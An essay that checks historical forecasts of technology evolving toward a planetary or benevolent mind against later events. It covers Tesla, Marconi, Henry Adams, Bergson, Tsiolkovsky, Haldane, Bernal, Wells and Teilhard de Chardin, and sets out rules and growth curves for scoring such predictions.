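# The track record of forecasts that technology is evolving toward a global or benevolent mind

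## What these forecasts claim and how they can be scored

Since about 1900, scientists, inventors, philosophers and theologians have forecast that technology continues cosmic or biological evolution and is heading toward a particular end. Many of these forecasts are now old enough to check. Some forecasters expect a planetary mind made of people and machines, others a unified humanity, and others a benevolent artificial intelligence far above the human level. The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin expected evolving consciousness to converge in a final unity. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with their computers by the middle of this century. All of these are *directed-arc forecasts*, meaning predictions that technology is moving toward a particular end state because history or nature tends that way.

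The electrical engineer Nikola Tesla made an early forecast of this kind. In *The Transmission Of Electric Energy Without Wires*, Tesla (1904) described a system of "World Telegraphy" in which a few central stations would send news all over the world. A cheap pocket device would record it, and the whole earth would become "a huge brain". Tesla added that the system would help to maintain peaceful relations. Such a network now exists, and ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, 76 per cent of the world's population, use the internet. But Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), a programme that counts armed conflicts, recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, eight of them between states. Both numbers are the highest since the count began in 1946. Because the count starts after two world wars, it cannot show that the world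 is more violent than it was in 1904, let alone that networks cause wars, but it gives no sign of the harmony Tesla had in mind.

In *The Transmission of Electrical Energy Without Wires*, Tesla (1905) argued that nations fight because they misunderstand each other, that misunderstanding comes from ignorance of other people's point of view, and that distance keeps people ignorant. On this reasoning, abolishing distance should bring peace. The first step is weak because two governments may understand each other perfectly and still fight over a province they both want. Tesla partly recognized this. In the same article, he admitted that every human being has an inherent fighting tendency, and he advertised a wirelessly steered torpedo that could strike from beyond the range of the largest gun.

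### Purpose, law and trend

Teleology means explaining a process by an end toward which it tends. Biologists often explain traits this way, as when they say that the heart's function is to pump blood and that this function helps explain why animals have hearts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) describes how philosophers justify such explanations. One account appeals to natural selection. Hearts exist today because ancestral hearts pumped blood and their owners left offspring. Another account appeals to feedback, as when a body holds its temperature by correcting every departure from it. Both accounts place the causes in the past or present, so neither requires a future state to act backwards in time, which was one of the biologist Ernst Mayr's worries about teleology.

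History as a whole did not arise by natural selection, because it did not compete with other histories and reproduce. Nor has anyone found a feedback mechanism that steers it toward a goal. A writer who claims that technology tends toward an end therefore needs another explanation of why it would.

In the oldest account, the universe itself has a purpose. Plato's *Timaeus* describes a divine craftsman who models the world on an eternal good outside it, whereas Aristotle located the goal within each living thing, as a principle of its own development. Teilhard's final unity, the Omega Point, is another account of cosmic purpose. Such accounts set no deadline, so if a century passes without any convergence, a believer can reply that it will come later. This is why critics complain that the claims are untestable.

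A forecast based on a natural law of growth claims more, so it has more ways to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on progress describes "universal historians" who looked for laws of development that would explain the past and predict the future. Hegel and Auguste Comte thought that ideas drove this development, while Marx thought that the means of production did. The entry notes that belief in inevitable progress came to look naive after the world wars. Belief in laws of purely technical growth survived better, perhaps because the wars did not slow it. The best-known current example is Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns". An article in Fortune summarizes its basic idea as the power of technology expanding at an exponential rate.

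A statistical trend, in which some quantity has risen for a while, is the most modest of these foundations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains the philosopher's argument that much prophecy about history came from mistaking trends for laws. A scientific law supports conditional predictions of the form "if X happens, Y will happen." Astronomers can turn these into unconditional predictions, such as the date of an eclipse, because the solar system is isolated and repetitive enough for them to say that the conditions hold. Human society is neither isolated nor repetitive. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, and someone who does not know those conditions cannot say when it will stop.

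Popper also argued that nobody can scientifically predict a history that depends on discoveries, because nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow. This argument does not rule out all technological forecasts. An engineer can reasonably expect cheaper computing next year without knowing which invention will make it possible, and Popper himself allowed that trends have practical uses. Some philosophers also deny that Popper ruled out laws of social development. Forecasts can be scored without settling that dispute, by asking what the forecaster's evidence supports. A curve drawn through past data supports a trend, but that is not enough to justify calling an outcome "inevitable".

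Forecasters quite easily come to treat a trend as a law. Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of MIT's Media Lab, wrote in the 1995 book *Being Digital* that the digital age, "like a force of nature", "cannot be denied or stopped". The evidence at the time was a few years of rapid growth. The passage is in a database of predictions at Elon University.

### Four claims in one sentence

A forecast that technology is evolving toward a global or benevolent mind usually combines several predictions, and it helps to separate them: what will grow (*direction*), when it will happen (*date*), that minds or societies will merge or cooperate (*unity*), and that the result will be good (*benevolence*).

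DevX's *Ray Kurzweil predicts millionfold intelligence increase by 2045* reports an interview in which Kurzweil said that we will expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045 and that this will deepen our awareness and consciousness. This forecast includes a direction (intelligence grows) and a date (2045). It also includes unity, because Kurzweil expects tiny machines in the capillaries to join brains to computers, so that "we" means people and machines combined. The deeper awareness is presumably a good thing, which adds benevolence. Any of these four parts could come true without the others. For example, machines might become a million times more capable by 2045 without merging with people, or people might merge with them and hate the result.

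If each of the four claims has a 70 per cent chance of being right and the chances are independent, the whole sentence has a 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent, chance of being right. Real claims are not independent, and the true figure could be a good deal higher, but it can never exceed the chance of the least likely claim. Readers tend to see that the direction was right and take that as support for the other claims.

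A communications network counts toward direction rather than unity, since people on the same network can still go to war with each other. Peace between nations is a form of cooperation, so it counts toward unity. Benevolence concerns whether people end up better off and, where a forecaster expects a new kind of mind, whether that mind treats them well.

Not every forecast has all four parts. In a radio interview for WNYC Studios, Kurzweil said that by 2045 we will have "multiplied the overall intelligence of the human/machine civilization a billionfold". This forecast includes a direction, a date and a union of people with machines, but not whether people will welcome the result. In the other interview, he gave a figure of a million rather than a billion. The two figures may measure different things, since one is for civilisation as a whole, but there is no agreed unit for either.

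### Why scoring is hard

Some forecasts cannot be proven wrong. For example, Negroponte wrote that governments would be "both larger and smaller" in fifty years, and almost any outcome would fit that description.

Other forecasts have no date. Kennedy (1926), in *Collier's Interview with Nikola Tesla*, recorded Tesla's later and bolder version of the huge brain, which would arrive "when wireless is perfectly applied". Tesla expected international boundaries to be "largely obliterated". If wireless is not yet perfectly applied, the fact that boundaries remain does not show that his forecast failed.

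The journalist Narodny (1912), in *Marconi's Plans for the World*, quoted the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi as predicting that war would become impossible once the wireless era arrived, "because it will make war ridiculous". The First World War began less than two years later. Marconi had also set a deadline, "within the next two generations", which passed by about 1970 at the latest, so the forecast can't be defended by saying that the wireless era has yet to come. Someone might otherwise say so, because Marconi's version of that era included power, heating and the fertilising of fields, all without wires.

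The end state may also be too far off for anyone to check, leaving only the earlier steps to score. Wiley (2017), in *Theologies of Information*, describes the last of Kurzweil's six epochs of evolution, in which intelligence spreads from Earth until it saturates the universe. Light takes about 2.5 million years to reach even the nearest large galaxy. Kurzweil adds that the awakened universe approaches infinite knowledge and infinite love but never reaches them, so even someone who could wait would have no final date on which to score the forecast.

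Admirers have credited both Teilhard and Tesla with predicting modern technology. Wiley recounts how Teilhard's idea of a layer of thought around the Earth, long dismissed as the work of a crank, was revived in the 1990s as a prophecy of the internet. Tesla's 1926 interview has drawn many tributes, including Open Culture's *Nikola Tesla Accurately Predicted the Rise of Wireless Technology & the Smartphone* (2025), and Snopes' *Did Nikola Tesla Describe Cell Phones in 1926?* (2021) confirmed that the much-shared quotation about a vest-pocket device is genuine. That prediction is impressive, but in the same interview Tesla also predicted aircraft that would carry no fuel because they would draw their power from the air, and he called this perhaps the most valuable application of all.

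Critics can also change a forecast when they restate it. According to an essay in The New Atlantis, Negroponte proclaimed that the internet would end nationalism and bring world peace. *Being Digital* makes the weaker claim that digital technology "can be a natural force drawing people into greater world harmony". The essay may well refer to a different remark, which is a good reason to score a specific, dated sentence rather than a forecaster's reputation.

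The last difficulty, which has no real cure, is that people pass on the forecasts that came true. For example, people on social media still share Tesla's century-old forecast of a pocket device, but not Marconi's forecast of wireless fertiliser. Nobody has a full list of what inventors and philosophers predicted in the 1900s, so nobody knows how many wrong forecasts were made for each right one. Any set of famous forecasts will therefore make the forecasters look more accurate than they were, and a correct forecast in it is weaker evidence than it seems.

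### The rules

Four rules deal with most of this.

1. Score the original wording, as near to the forecaster's own sentence as the record allows.
2. Fix the date of the forecast, and give no credit for anything that people could already see by then.
3. Say what would have counted as failure. If nothing would have, the claim gets no score at all, neither a hit nor a miss.
4. Ask how a simple rival forecast would have done. The usual rivals are "things stay as they are" and "the present trend goes on".

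The third rule is hard to apply fairly to old forecasts because the scorer already knows about later events, such as the outbreak of war in 1914. The best substitute is to base the test on the forecaster's own words.

Tesla's forecast has a mixed record by these measures. On direction, a simple forecast in 1904 that messages would keep getting cheaper and travelling further, as they had since the first telegraphs, would have done well. Tesla did better by specifically predicting a pocket device, but was wrong about how it would work. In the 1905 article, Tesla denied that ordinary electromagnetic waves had any commercial future in signalling, yet those waves now carry every mobile phone call. On timing, the 1904 article gives no date to score. In the 1905 article, Tesla promised a portable receiver for news, speeches and songs "within a few years", but regular broadcasting was about fifteen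 years away.

Forecasts of unity are harder to score. In 1904 Tesla wrote only that the system would "add materially" to peaceful relations, which can't be scored because a defender can always say that the wars would otherwise have been worse. The 1926 forecast that boundaries would be obliterated can fail, and so far it has, since the world has many more international boundaries now than it had then. The rival forecast that nations would go on quarrelling did better. The peace forecast is also older than Tesla's version. The New Atlantis essay, drawing on Tom Standage's account of the telegraph, quotes Victorian observers who expected the telegraph to remove the causes of misunderstanding and bind humanity in peace. People have since made the same forecast for wireless and the internet, and that record is the starting point for judging it when someone makes it for the next medium.

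### Three curves

Many directed-arc forecasts rest on a rising curve, and what they predict depends heavily on which curve the forecaster assumes. In the formulas below, x is the quantity, x₀ is its starting value, and t is the time since the start.

Exponential growth has a fixed doubling time:

x = x₀ · e^(rt)

Here r is the growth rate, and the doubling time stays constant at about 0.693 divided by r. The quantity becomes enormous but is finite on every date.

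Hyperbolic growth has a doubling time that shrinks to zero at a finite date, T:

x = x₀ · T / (T − t)

At any moment, the next doubling takes half the time left before T. If T is 100 years away, the first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25, the next 12.5, and infinitely many doublings fit into the century. At T, the formula divides by zero. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, and several writers have fitted such curves to all of history and read off a date for T. No physical quantity can follow the curve all the way to T, so growth must depart from it sooner.

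Logistic growth speeds up, slows down and levels off at a ceiling, K:

x = K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1) · e^(−rt))

Logistic growth is fastest halfway to its ceiling. The share of people who use the internet must eventually follow some curve of this general kind, because it cannot exceed 100 per cent. ITU puts the share at 74 per cent for 2025 and 76 per cent for 2026, and if it kept growing by the same proportion each year, it would pass that limit in about ten years.

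All three quantities in the table start at 100 and initially grow by 1 per cent a year. The hyperbola has its singularity at year 100, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 111 | 111 | 110 |
| 20 | 122 | 125 | 122 |
| 50 | 165 | 200 | 162 |
| 90 | 246 | 1,000 | 232 |
| 99 | 269 | 10,000 | 250 |
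| 100 | 272 | no value | 252 |
| 200 | 739 | no value | 506 |
| 500 | 14,841 | no value | 966 |

At year 20, measurements accurate to about 3 per cent could not distinguish these curves, and estimates of most things that happened centuries ago are much less accurate. Yet one curve reaches infinity within a lifetime, another grows without limit, and the third levels off. The exponential and logistic curves are still close at year 100, and they stay close for longer if the ceiling is higher. With K at 10,000, the logistic curve would be within 5 per cent of the exponential even at year 200. Early data contain almost no information about where the ceiling is, or whether there is one, so a forecaster who picks a curve at that stage must base the choice on something other than the data.

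## Life force, acceleration and the world brain, 1900 to 1945

In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams used a curve to calculate the year in which human thought would reach its limit. He had been looking for a way to measure history as physicists measure motion, and found one in the electric dynamos at the Paris exposition of 1900. Hatch shows in *History, Science, and Metaphor* that Adams had half expected to find something of the kind. That November he wrote to a friend that "the fellow who gets to 1930 will wish he hadn't". The Great Depression was under way by 1930, but almost any bad year would have made the remark look right.

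### Adams's square roots

In "A Law of Acceleration", an essay dated 1904, Adams measured progress by the useful power the world got from coal, which he reckoned had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. (Yale Union, an arts centre, reprints the whole essay in *In Comparison*, its programme note for a film about brickmaking.) He checked this rate against the power of ocean steamers. In 1905 a passenger could hire the use of 30,000 horsepower to cross the ocean, and halving that figure every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams thought accurate enough. He had no figures for earlier centuries. He suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century, remarked that the period "matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted", and carried the same rate back to 1400 to save trouble.

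Adams expected every American alive in 2000 to "know how to control unlimited power". Steamers are a fair test because he chose them himself. Nine more doublings would have given a liner of about 15 million horsepower by 1995. The most powerful liner ever built, the *United States* of 1952, had about 240,000, which is three doublings. World coal output in 2000 was roughly six times that of 1900, far short of the thousandfold increase that ten doublings would give, even allowing for better engines. He also wrote that bombs would double in force every ten years if the rates held. The largest bombs grew much faster than that until 1961, when the Soviet Union tested one of about 50 megatons, and nobody has exploded a larger one since. Adams was right about the direction, but steamer power did not keep doubling at the fixed rate he assumed.

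Adams calculated an end date in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", which he dated 1 January 1909. His brother Brooks published it after Adams's death, in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). Adams borrowed his central image from chemistry. Water changes abruptly into steam, and he believed human thought had changed just as abruptly from a religious phase to a mechanical one in about 1600, the age of Galileo and Bacon. He expected an electric phase and an "ethereal" phase to follow. The physicist Willard Gibbs's phase rule relates the number of phases that can coexist to the number of conditions, such as temperature and pressure, that can vary freely. The rule doesn't include time, so Adams had to find his rate of change elsewhere.

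He first tried a comet falling toward the sun, but the comet sped up far too slowly. Society, by his estimate, had a thousand times more force in 1900 than in 1800. He therefore took a "law of squares" from electricity, in which each phase moves at the square of the speed of the phase before it. On this law each phase lasts only the square root of the time:

next phase = √(previous phase), both in years

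Adams's rule takes a mechanical phase of 300 years and gives a religious phase of 90,000 years before it and an electric phase of √300 years after it. Adams rounded √300 to 17.5 (it is nearer 17.3), so the electric phase ends in 1917. The ethereal phase follows for √17.5 years, or about four, and would "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". Adams added that a physicist might want the mechanical phase to run for another hundred years, in which case the ethereal phase would last until about 2025. His arithmetic is right in both cases.

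Adams's forecast depends on when the mechanical phase ended, and he was not sure. He allowed that a physicist might date its end to about 1870, when the dynamo was introduced, or that another fifty years of experience might be needed. The table shows the forecast for all four cases.

| Mechanical phase | Electric phase | Ethereal phase | Limit of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 to 1870 | 16.4 years | 4.1 years | 1890 |
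| 1600 to 1900 | 17.3 years | 4.2 years | 1921 |
| 1600 to 1950 | 18.7 years | 4.3 years | 1973 |
| 1600 to 2000 | 20.0 years | 4.5 years | 2024 or 2025 |

In every row, the date is the boundary Adams picked plus 20 to 25 years from the square roots. With the first boundary, thought would have reached its limit nineteen years before he wrote the essay.

A worse problem is that the square root of a length of time depends on the unit, and a law of nature cannot depend on that choice. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, which gives 60 months, or five years. Doing the whole calculation in months would put the limit of thought in 1905, while doing it in centuries would put it in about 2205.

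Adams's series also doesn't converge on a date, so it has no singularity, unlike the hyperbolas that later writers fitted to history. Repeated square roots of a number above 1 approach 1, so later phases would last about 2.0 years, then 1.4, then 1.2, and could continue forever without any lasting less than a year. Adams stopped at the ethereal phase because he thought that thinking in terms of ether meant studying thought itself, through pure mathematics and metaphysics, and that no further phase could follow.

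Adams's forecast that thought would run out of possibilities in 1921 failed. Physicists worked out quantum mechanics in the mid-1920s, and Alan Turing described the universal computing machine in 1936. By then physicists had largely given up the ether, for which Adams had named his last phase. His alternative date of 2025 also failed, because people and machines have gone on making discoveries since. Machines were by then doing a good deal of work that had once needed human thought, but Adams had not described a thinking machine. Only his dates can be tested, because he left open what would follow the limit, which might be a long stationary period or a change as surprising as that of "the worm to the butterfly".

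How seriously Henry Adams meant this is unclear. His brother Brooks wrote that Henry "dearly loved paradox" but was also intensely serious about his philosophy. Henry left it to physicists to work out the proper formula.

Adams did not expect the result to be good, either. Hatch compares him with Nikola Tesla, who also believed in acceleration but was more hopeful about the future. In an article of 1900, Tesla treated humanity as a mass that forces speed up or slow down, using much the same vocabulary as Adams. Tesla concluded that food, peace and work would increase human energy, and that people would harness more of the sun's. Adams thought that society was already using about as much energy as it could get, and expected it to run down into disorder.

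### Evolution without a destination

The French philosopher Henri Bergson, who is closely associated with the idea of a life force, offered no date because he thought nobody could foresee where evolution was going. In *Creative Evolution* (1907) he rejected "radical mechanism", the view that a sufficiently powerful mind could calculate the whole future from the present. He also rejected "radical finalism", the view, which he found in Leibniz, that living things carry out a programme that was there from the start. Bergson called finalism "only inverted mechanism" because it replaces the push of the past with the pull of the future. He objected to both views because they treat the future as already settled, so that nothing new can arise over time.

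Bergson admitted that his own theory was nearer to finalism. In it, all living things share one original impetus, the *élan vital*, which divides among species as a gust of wind divides at a street corner. This common origin gives them some harmony, but they also fight, because each species uses its share of the impetus for its own ends. They have no common goal. "It would be futile to try to assign to life an end," he wrote. We can look back at the road life has taken and describe it as if life had been aiming somewhere, but that description can never serve as a forecast. Writers who count Bergson among the believers in a destination misread him, and his 1907 book contains no prediction to score.

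By 1932 Bergson was more willing to talk about the future. He argued that tools are artificial organs, so machines that burn coal and oil had given humanity an enormous body, but its soul had not grown and was now too weak to steer. He blamed this gap for the social and international troubles of the day, and thought that only a spiritual renewal, a "bigger soul", could close it. He thought mysticism also needed machines, because hungry people can think about little except food. He ended by calling the universe "a machine for the making of gods", which seems to give it a purpose after all. But he insisted that people must decide whether to fulfil that purpose, and even whether they wanted to go on living.

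Two of his remarks from 1932 can be checked. He thought that demand for cars as a luxury might soon fade, as the craze for cloves and cinnamon had, but there are now well over a billion cars. He also warned, correctly, that one side in a war would before long have a secret means of annihilating the other. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan thirteen years later. The renewal that was supposed to meet this danger is described too vaguely to check.

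Samuel Alexander was one of two British thinkers who tried to keep the idea of ascending levels without Bergson's impetus. In *Space, Time, and Deity* (1920), he described the world as a hierarchy in which matter, life and mind appear in turn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Samuel Alexander* places him among the "British Emergentists". In the chapter *Deity and God*, he argued that time carries the world toward a level above mind, which he called deity. "What that quality is we cannot know," he wrote, just as a creature with no mind could not have known what mind would be. But he was sure it would not simply be a bigger mind. He also denied that a crowd or a nation has a mind of its own, since its members merely affect one another, and this counts against reading him as a prophet of the planetary mind.

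The psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan explained why such a level is unpredictable in *Emergence*, the first lecture of his *Emergent Evolution* (1923). When carbon combines with sulphur, a chemist can predict the weight of the compound by adding the two weights. Morgan held that nobody could predict some of its other properties without having seen an example. He thought life and mind were unpredictable in the same way. He did not invoke a special force to push evolution upward, and he allowed that higher things can break down into lower ones. Chemists have since learned to calculate many properties that Morgan thought unforeseeable, so his example is weaker now. But if he was right about the next level, nobody can know in advance that it will be wise or kind.

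### World government by 2017

Russian writers of the same period, later called cosmists, were much more specific. They believed that humanity was meant to master nature and settle the universe. The Moscow librarian Nikolai Fedorov, who died in 1903, taught that science should abolish death and bring every dead ancestor back to life, and that the other planets would provide the room. He presented this as a task rather than a prediction and gave no date, and it has not been achieved. Smithsonian Magazine's *Konstantin Tsiolkovsky Slept Here* traces Fedorov's influence on Tsiolkovsky, a schoolteacher. The geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky, who helped develop the idea of the noosphere, also belongs to this group.

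Tsiolkovsky was a serious scientist who in 1903 became the first person to publish the mathematics of leaving the Earth by rocket (Siddiqi, 2015, *Space Enthusiasms*). His best-known sentence, from a 1911 letter, is that "one cannot live in the cradle forever", meaning the Earth (European Space Agency [ESA], 2003). It forecasts that people will leave but doesn't say by when.

Tsiolkovsky's novel *Outside the Earth* first came out in 1916 and in a longer form in 1920, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Tsiolkovsky, Konstantin*. An English version, in his collection *The Call of the Cosmos*, has a chapter on the state of mankind in 2017. An elected congress of all nations has governed the world for more than seventy years, and "wars were impossible." Everyone speaks a universal language as well as their own, the population has trebled in a century, and airships carry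 thousands of tons of freight. On 1 January 2017 twenty people take off by rocket from a Himalayan valley, and within a year of their message home a thousand more rockets are ready to take settlers.

A novelist may choose a setting without believing in it, so the chapter should count for less than a signed prediction, but it does show which changes Tsiolkovsky thought would come easily. He put world government seventy years ahead of space travel. People reached space first, with Yuri Gagarin's flight in 1961, and there is still no world government. The Wire, which checked the story once 2017 had passed, puts the error on spaceflight at sixty years, presumably counting from the first satellite. By 2017 the population had grown about fourfold. The congress has a rough counterpart in the United Nations General Assembly, which first met in 1946, just within his seventy years. But its delegates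 represent governments, it cannot make binding laws for the world, and in 2017 there were still wars, including in Syria and Yemen.

Tsiolkovsky was thus too cautious in his technical forecasts and far too hopeful in his political ones. Encyclopedia Astronautica describes his 1926 plan of space exploration as sixteen stages leading to the colonisation of the universe. The early stages concern rockets, spacesuits and orbiting greenhouses, and engineers have built versions of most of these. The perfection of the individual and society is a later stage, between settling the solar system and settling the Milky Way. His idea of perfection may not have been what his readers wanted. RussianSpaceWeb reports that in writings published after the Soviet period he advocated creating a "better" human race, though a specialist it quotes says that eugenics was not a large part of his philosophy.

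### Linked brains

In the 1920s, British scientists wrote about remaking the human body. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane published *Daedalus, or Science and the Future* in 1924, based on a 1923 lecture. Part of it is an imaginary essay by a "rather stupid" undergraduate 150 years later, who records that scientists produced the first baby grown outside the womb in 1951 and that France was producing 60,000 a year by 1968. No one has yet grown a human baby entirely outside the body. The first baby from an egg fertilised in a laboratory was born in 1978, after her mother had carried her in the womb.

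Haldane expected too much too soon from biology, which he understood far better than power stations, but he underestimated how quickly energy technology would change. He supposed that in four hundred years England might be covered with windmills, with the surplus power stored as hydrogen. Wind already supplies about 30 per cent of Britain's electricity, though very little of it is used to make hydrogen. He also doubted that atomic power would ever pay, but Britain opened a commercial-scale nuclear station in 1956.

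Haldane suggested that applied science tends to "magnify injustices until they become too intolerable to be borne", at which point ordinary people put a stop to them. He did not claim that science itself makes people good. His account offers a mechanism, which most hopeful forecasts lack, but it works only if the people who suffer the injustice survive it and have the power to end it. Bertrand Russell replied in *Icarus* the same year that science would more likely strengthen whoever was already in charge. People have not yet abolished modern war, although it has become about as intolerable as Haldane expected.

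The physicist J. D. Bernal opened *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) by warning that "there are two futures, the future of desire and the future of fate", and that people had never learned to tell them apart. He then imagined humans giving up their bodies one organ at a time until only the brain was left, in a cylinder, connected to artificial senses and limbs. He reasoned that if a wire could connect a nerve to a machine, it could also connect that nerve to a cell in another person's brain. People connected this way would share feelings and memories, and would in time work as a "dual or multiple organism". This compound mind would hardly ever die, because new brains could replace old ones while its memories carried on.

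The first step of Bernal's forecast has happened. Surgeons implant electrodes that let deaf people hear and paralysed people move a cursor. Brain-to-brain links are at a much earlier stage. In 2019 researchers at the University of Washington published an experiment in which two people watched a block-stacking game while a computer read their decisions from their scalps. The computer sent these decisions to a third person's brain by magnetic pulses, which the person saw as flashes of light meaning "rotate" or "don't rotate". The link was slow and carried only these simple instructions, which is far short of shared memory. Bernal gave no firm date, so the rest of his forecast could still come true.

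Although he forecast unity, he also expected many people to find the change repulsive, and thought that humanity might split in two. The altered minds would leave for space, and the Earth might become "a human zoo", so well managed that the people in it would not know that anyone was watching them. Readers may disagree about whether this arrangement would be benevolent.

In a 1926 *Collier's* interview, Tesla said that wireless would convert the Earth into a huge brain, but added that it already is one, "all things being particles of a real and rhythmic whole". That makes his claim less of a prediction than it looks. If the Earth was already a brain before most people owned a radio, then the success or failure of wireless could not show whether he was right.

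### Wells's encyclopaedia and his despair

The English novelist H. G. Wells proposed that people build a world brain. *World Brain* (1938) collects his talks and essays on a permanent world encyclopaedia, which editors would keep up to date and copy onto microfilm. Any student anywhere could use a projector to examine an exact replica of any book or document. Wells wrote that the whole of human memory could be, and "probably in a short time" would be, open to everyone.

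Wells predicted the direction of change excellently. Libraries were already using microfilm in the 1930s, so he gets no credit for predicting the device, but few people then imagined access for everyone. The short time he predicted turned out to be about sixty years, until the web reached ordinary households, and copyright still keeps many books out of reach. Admirers of the web and Wikipedia have claimed him as a forerunner ever since.

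Wells wanted the encyclopaedia for the sake of peace. It was to "hold men's minds together in something like a common interpretation of reality", and without it he saw no hope of more than a passing relief from the world's troubles. This makes the encyclopaedia necessary for peace, but Wells often wrote as if it would also be sufficient. The Second World War began the year after the book came out, but that does not test his idea, because nobody had built the encyclopaedia. The web is a better test, though still an unfair one, because it has no central editors and publishes conflicting interpretations of reality. People who can look up most of the world's knowledge on their phones still disagree about what is true, though a defender of Wells can fairly answer that he never meant them to sort it out alone.

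Seven years later, Wells gave up. In *Mind at the End of Its Tether* (1945), the last book he published before his death in 1946, he declared that "the end of everything we call life is close at hand". He was in his late seventies and ill, and had stayed in London through the bombing. The war must have contributed to his change of mind, but the reason he gave was that events no longer held together in a way that let a person sketch the pattern of things to come. Everything was now "driving anyhow to anywhere at a steadily increasing velocity".

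Wells's later pessimism makes more sense in light of his 1902 lecture, *The Discovery of the Future*. In it he admitted that he could not show why some catastrophe should not wipe out humanity, but he believed that none would because he had faith in "coherency and purpose in the world". When he lost that faith, he had no other reason to expect things to turn out well. He did not consider that the world might have no pattern and still carry on. The world's population has more than tripled since 1945.

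Even then, he thought a small, highly adaptable minority might survive by becoming something no longer human. He wrote in the last chapter that ordinary man was finished, but that his own temperament would not let him believe there would be no such minority.

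## The noosphere of Teilhard and Vernadsky, 1922 to 1965

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin found hope for humanity in the Second World War in the same year that Wells gave up on ordinary man. His essay *A Great Event Foreshadowed*, finished in Peking on Christmas Day 1945, called the two world wars "two successive turns of the screw", because each had thrown armies, refugees and economies together and left humanity more tightly bound. He thought this process was irresistible and "essentially benevolent", and that it was giving the Earth a *noosphere*, a layer of thought that surrounds the planet much as living things do.

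The word "noosphere" dates from Paris in the 1920s. The Russian geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky lectured at the Sorbonne in 1922 and 1923, and the English edition of his book *The Biosphere* (1926) records that Teilhard and the philosopher Édouard Le Roy knew of the lectures. Le Roy was using the word in public by 1927 and gave Teilhard some of the credit for it. Most readers first saw it much later because the Church prevented Teilhard from publishing his books. He wrote *The Phenomenon of Man* in the 1930s, but it wasn't published until 1955, the year he died. Most of his forecasts are in the shorter essays of *The Future of Mankind* (1959).

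### From particles to a planetary mind

Teilhard's argument in the 1945 essay starts from the supposition that every particle in the universe has some degree of consciousness, which increases with the particle's complexity. On this view, consciousness is too faint to notice in an atom. It begins to show in viruses, at about a million atoms, grows stronger with cells and nervous systems, and becomes thought in the human brain. He called this a law, but he gave no way of measuring complexity or consciousness. Without one, the law amounts to the observation that animals with elaborate brains seem more aware than animals without them, plus a guess that even atoms are slightly conscious.

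Teilhard de Chardin, in *The Formation of the Noosphere* (1947), explained why the branches of humanity don't drift apart as those of other species do. People can reflect, meaning that they know that they know, and this lets them talk, teach and learn from strangers. Their most important inheritance passes through schools and libraries instead of chromosomes, so a discovery made in one branch of the species can reach all the others. This part of his account has held up well. In *Teilhard's Formation of the Noosphere* (2021), a line-by-line commentary on the essay, the philosopher Clément Vidal notes that researchers now study the same thing as cultural evolution.

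Teilhard's next argument was geometric. The Earth is a closed sphere, so a growing population cannot spread outward forever, and travel and news bring people closer still by extending each person's reach. He concluded that people would have to unite. Crowding has increased since he wrote, with land per person falling from about six hectares to less than two. But crowding guarantees only contact, and people who cannot move away from each other may also fight.

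In Teilhard's account, machines serve as the nerves of the noosphere. Each invention depends on others, so all the machines on Earth "tend to form a single, vast, organized mechanism". He thought radio and television already joined people in a kind of shared awareness, and that the new electronic computers would speed up thought. He found it reassuring that machines were also putting people out of work, because this freed them for research. He compared the whole system to a brain, but noted the large difference that people, unlike nerve cells, think. He also admitted that no superhuman "I" had yet appeared in it.

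Finally, he argued that growing unanimity must reach a limit, since "every cone has an apex", and that humanity's thought would gather there around a single focal point. This does not follow, because agreement could stop growing well short of unanimity. For example, people could always agree about arithmetic and still disagree about God.

### Where God comes in

Beyond the apex, Teilhard expected consciousness to break out of space and time toward an "ultra-center" that would preserve everything irreplaceable in the world. In *The Phenomenon of Man* he called this the Omega Point. The physicist Frank Tipler later used the same name for a different idea. Teilhard brought in "the problem of God" only at this point in his argument, and he maintained that everything before it was science. The book's conclusion ends with St Paul's "God all in all".

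Theology enters earlier than that, however. In *Faith in Peace* (1947), Teilhard de Chardin considered whether humanity might fail to unite. He answered that the universe would then have failed too, and that nothing could prevent the universe from succeeding. As a palaeontologist, he knew that many lineages had failed, so his confidence cannot have come from the fossil record.

Teilhard de Chardin made a similar leap the following year in *The Human Rebound of Evolution and its Consequences*. He argued that evolution now depends on human striving, and that people would stop striving if they believed that everything would end in nothing. He concluded that consciousness must survive the death of the planet, unless the world has "a fault in its construction". But even if people need this belief to keep striving, that does not make it true.

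### Certain, on conditions

Teilhard's admirers and critics both tend to forget that his forecast was conditional. People would need faith in the future, which in *Faith in Man* he defined as a conviction that mankind has higher states ahead of it, "to be achieved by struggle". Until enough of them shared it, attempts to unite would fail. They would also need to respect one another and tell the truth. He thought lying, a fairly minor evil in small groups, was becoming a major obstacle to the noosphere. In an early essay, *A Note on Progress*, he denied that he was trying to prove "a necessary or infallible line of progress". Humanity would come of age and then choose freely between arrogant independence and love.

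Yet in 1947 Teilhard wrote that peace "is certain: it is only a matter of time". Time's *The Noosphere Revisited* reported that he expected people to reach unity "inevitably but freely", two conditions that are hard to reconcile.

Teilhard tried to resolve this difficulty with a statistical argument that any individual may resist, but human freedom taken as a whole could not err. An insurer reasons like this when it predicts next year's deaths without knowing who will die. But the insurer has millions of customers, long records, and mostly independent deaths, while Teilhard had one humanity and no record of earlier ones. The choices that matter most for peace are not independent either, since a few people in two or three capitals could commit everyone to a nuclear war.

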